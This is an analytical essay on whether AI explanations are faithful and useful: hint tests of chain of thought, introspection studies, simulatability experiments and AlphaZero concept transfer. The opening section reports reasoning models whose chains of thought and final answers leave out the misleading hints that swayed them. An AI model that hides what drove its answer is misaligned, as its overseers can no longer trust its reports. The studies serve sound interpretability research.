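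In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared the chain of thought with the final answer users see. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 questions with six types of misleading hint. Young selected the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option the hint suggested, and searched both texts for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where such words appeared | Share of cases |
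|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In the chain of thought and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

People who read only the final answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two thirds of cases. The chain of thought looks much more informative, but two features of the method probably overstate this or make the result harder to interpret. Some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", are very common, and a chain of thought with thousands of words may contain them for other reasons. The selection also includes cases where the hint made no difference. If a model gets a four-option question wrong without any hint, it will pick the hinted option about a third of the time by chance, and in those cases there is no influence to report.

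These problems do not easily explain the large differences between models. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a word connected with the hint, although 93 percent of its chains of thought did. For Qwen3.5-27B, such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 19.6 percent of cases. The results also varied with the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the chain of thought and the answer in 58.8 percent of cases. When it was an answer that the model had supposedly given before, they mentioned it only in the chain of thought in 72.2 percent of cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study that had a language model judge the explanations, also found that faithfulness varied by about 50 percentage points between models. Tests on one model therefore do not show how far to trust another model's explanations.

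### Incomplete explanations

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still be partly right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network's calculation involves a huge number of simultaneous steps, so no short text can mention everything that influenced it.

They first repeated the test with three small language models, counting only cases where adding the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. By the usual standard, at least 80 percent of the explanations were unfaithful. Then they replaced each of these chains of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the settings, and in up to 60 percent in one. In another test, they altered a model's parameters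 to make it unlearn single steps of its reasoning, and this often changed the answer.

These tests show that the written steps affect the answer, but not that they give the reason for it. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for option B without mentioning the professor, and those arguments lead it to answer B. Deleting the arguments would change the answer, so the text passes the test. But a reader would wrongly expect the model to choose B even without the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava found this kind of indirect influence, with part of a hint's effect passing through chains of thought that never mentioned it.

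They also had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention it rose to almost 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many explanations were merely incomplete. However, if each explanation had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 percent, and someone who read only one would still miss the hint 87 percent of the time. Someone who read all 16 would be more likely to see the hint, but would have to work out which of the factors mentioned made the difference. More attempts hardly helped for hints in metadata or marked with black squares.

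Their distinction is still useful, because an incomplete explanation can be good enough when the factor it omits is absent. For example, a statement about which symptoms a model considers may predict its diagnoses well in a clinic where nobody adds hints to the model's input. The statement becomes dangerous when people rely on it to rule out other influences.

### Reports of internal states

Other researchers have examined whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state. They usually use concept injection, in which they add the pattern for a concept to the model's internal activity and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes answer correctly. For instance, when the researchers injected the pattern for text in capital letters, a model described an "overly intense,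 high-volume concept". The best model detected injections in only about a fifth of trials, and the paper warns that the results may not hold when nobody interferes with the model's activity.

An injected pattern might just make related words more likely, so that the model names the concept without detecting anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by injecting the concept during the first part of a conversation and removing it before asking the question, so the written conversation is identical with and without the injection. A 32-billion-parameter model's answers still contained information about whether the researchers had injected a concept, and which one. The paper suggests that traces of the concept remain in the network and that later calculations use them to answer. It doesn't claim that the model monitors its own states in any richer sense.

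*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- The report describes the internal state correctly.
- Changing that state would change the report.
- The influence runs inside the network, so the model cannot be inferring its state from something odd in its earlier output.
- The report comes from a representation of the state itself, and does not merely translate the state into words.

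A model can fail to report a state even when it contains the necessary information. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a "pain state" that changed models' behaviour. The researchers could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer, and could train the model to name it without error. Yet apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than in comparable control conditions. So if a model does not report an influence, we cannot conclude that the influence is absent or that the model could not have reported it.

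The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. In support of such access, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it used information not contained in its past behaviour. By contrast, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assign to those sentences. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than other models' replies did.

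Introspection in this sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for stating a criterion. A correct report of an injected concept describes one state at one moment and does not cover other inputs. A model could also state a criterion without introspecting. For example, it could derive from its past answers the rule that it rejects every loan application from people under 21. People could apply this rule to the next applicant and test it, but deriving it would not be introspection, since any outsider with the same records could have found it.

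### Predicting the next answer

A self-report is usable as a criterion if it improves predictions about cases that the model has not yet seen. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this improvement. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation mentions the first patient's blood pressure and the similar patient's is much higher, the second model has a reason to predict a different answer.

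The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study. The researchers also conclude that a model's own explanations contain information that an outside observer could not supply. This is the best evidence so far that self-explanations can be informative and not just plausible. It does not conflict with the results on planted hints, because an explanation that names blood pressure can help predict a model's answers for most patients and still leave out a professor's opinion that would have changed the answer.

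But a language model made the predictions, and it may have picked up on wording that means nothing to people. Each explanation also concerned a single patient. To get a general criterion, researchers could ask the model being explained to state a rule in advance, then give that rule, unchanged, to people who have never seen the model's answers. These people would predict its answers to new cases, including some where the rule goes against common sense. Without such cases, they could do well by guessing the sensible answer, as with the school method of addition.

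### How rarely researchers ask people

Researchers who try to make networks understandable test their explanations on people less often than one would expect. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory worked with a librarian to search a large database of scientific papers. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mention explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of these also contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user interview". The researchers read the 253 papers and found that 128 had tested their explanations on people, 109 had not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

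This figure is probably too low, because the researchers did not check the other 18,001 papers. They searched for words like "human" and "user" combined with words like "experiment", "test" and "evaluation", but not with "study", so they would have counted a paper as untested if it mentioned a "user study" and used none of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues say that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7 percent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had involved users. The true share is uncertain, but both counts suggest that most papers on explainable AI do not test their explanations on people.

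Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In others, participants only said whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one.

Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior is better than asking for their opinion of it. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked trained participants to predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated people's income from a table of facts. Participants made predictions first without explanations and later with them. They also predicted what a model would do after a change to the input. Of the five explanation methods, LIME clearly helped participants make predictions about the tables, and a method based on typical examples helped them predict the effects of changed inputs. Participants'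 ratings of an explanation did not indicate how much it helped them.

The ability to predict a model's behavior from its explanations is called simulatability. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests it for language models that explain their own answers, with both people and language models as predictors. Such tests need to compare predictions made with and without the explanation. If a model answers 90 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, a well-informed person can predict most of its answers without knowing anything about how it works.

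### When a readable model makes people worse

In a series of experiments with 3,800 participants, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people benefit from seeing a model's formula. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight properties of an apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw how much each property added to the predicted price, while others saw only the predicted price.

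People who saw the formula with two properties were better at predicting the model's output, as one would hope with a criterion that fits on one line. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely when those were good, and people who could see a formula were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments. The researchers think the additional numbers distracted people from these mistakes.

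Understanding a criterion and using it to catch errors are therefore different abilities. The participants had enough information to see that the formula would fail on an apartment such as a small one with three bathrooms. Doing so required comparing the formula with their own knowledge of apartments, and the numbers on the screen may have distracted them. The result is a good reason to test a criterion on the task people will use it for. It does not support using opaque models, because someone who cannot see the formula cannot find out in advance where it will fail.

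Whether heatmaps help depends on what people have to find out. Julien Colin and colleagues (2022) showed 1,150 participants the outputs of image classifiers, with or without heatmaps, and asked them to predict the outputs for new images. Heatmaps helped when a classifier separated huskies from wolves by relying on the background, and when a classifier distinguished kinds of leaves that the participants did not know. They did not help participants predict a classifier's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Standard computer measures of a heatmap's quality predicted poorly whether it would help people.

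Location is enough to suggest a rule in the husky task, as it is with the source tag in the horse pictures, but it isn't enough when a mistake depends on a texture or shape within the object.

Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used a similar test for single neurons and other units in vision models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that did not, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units in nine models. Units in larger and newer models were no easier to predict than those in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and in some recent models they were harder to predict.

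This is evidence against the hope that networks become readable on their own as they improve. It does not directly contradict Cammarata's claim that better architectures produce cleaner neurons, because he studied neurons at length before judging them, while these participants saw a handful of examples. A person who needs a few seconds to see a V shape in cats and cars might well fail the shorter test. But the participants could not adjust their judgement after seeing the answer. Someone who wants to support a claim about clean neurons could run this test on the networks Cammarata considers clean.

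### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The participants in all these studies already had the concepts they needed, such as bathrooms or backgrounds. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people concepts found only in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero combines this network with a search through possible continuations. It learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and plays better than any person.

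The researchers looked for concepts by comparing the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered. For each concept, they wanted a list of numbers v, most of them zero, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at every step, where z is the network's internal activity for a position and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The list v then measures something that increases, or at least does not fall behind, when AlphaZero follows its plan. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

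Most of the lists were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if this training helped it with new examples. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 percent of the rest because human games could account for them as well as AlphaZero's own games could, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

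Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied three or four concepts each. They first solved four puzzles per concept, where the correct answer was the move AlphaZero would play. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, including the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. This also tested simulatability, since the players had to predict what a network would do.

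| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before and 47 percent after. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (how much an average typically varies by chance) of 0.12. That seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

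It is also unclear what caused the improvement. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may simply look for surprising moves, whatever the concept. The researchers mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. For the weaker version of AlphaZero, they addressed the problem by comparing training on examples of a concept with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped less. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions would provide the same comparison for people, though few players are this strong.

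The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another one. One player found the right move before the lesson but missed the right one in a new puzzle afterwards.

### A statement or a skill

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, without a name or description for any concept. The method does not produce descriptions. Schut and colleagues argue that ordinary words would make a new concept sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept might need a new word.

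The players and researchers could state reasons for moves in single positions. In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to another square to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of the opponent's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and still stand better. If the pawn has not advanced, the same sacrifice loses. Anyone with a chess program can check this by moving the pawn back, so the pawn's square is a proper criterion for when the sacrifice works in this position.

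In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and prepares to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers write that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description is that the concept exploits the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by placing pieces better. That description would fit a large share of strong chess moves, so hardly any position could refute it. Yet the player who studied the concept went from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4.

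The chess players got better at recognising when a type of plan applies, but without a shared statement that others could test. Their skill is therefore closer to Ryle's "knowing how" than to a criterion. By contrast, the eye doctors who learned to tell male from female retinas used signs that their teachers could name. Still, the chess study weakens the view that people cannot grasp a network's concepts without words for them, because people can sometimes learn them from examples.

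People who have learned a concept as a skill may also be able to put it into words. To test this, one could ask the grandmasters to write down what they had learned and give only the text to players of similar strength who have not seen the puzzles. If these players then predicted AlphaZero's moves better than before, the text would contain at least part of a criterion. If players improved only by studying the examples, the concept would remain a skill for the time being.

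The list of numbers v can be checked in a different way. If v is right, AlphaZero's preferred continuation in any new position should increase the measured quantity more than the alternatives do, and a computer can calculate whether it does. The 2023 version also reports a test of familiar chess themes, using puzzles labelled by theme. When the researchers shifted the network's internal activity in the direction of a theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so the network does use such directions to choose moves. For the new concepts, a person can use a computer to apply v to any position and test the result, but nobody can yet say in words what v measures.
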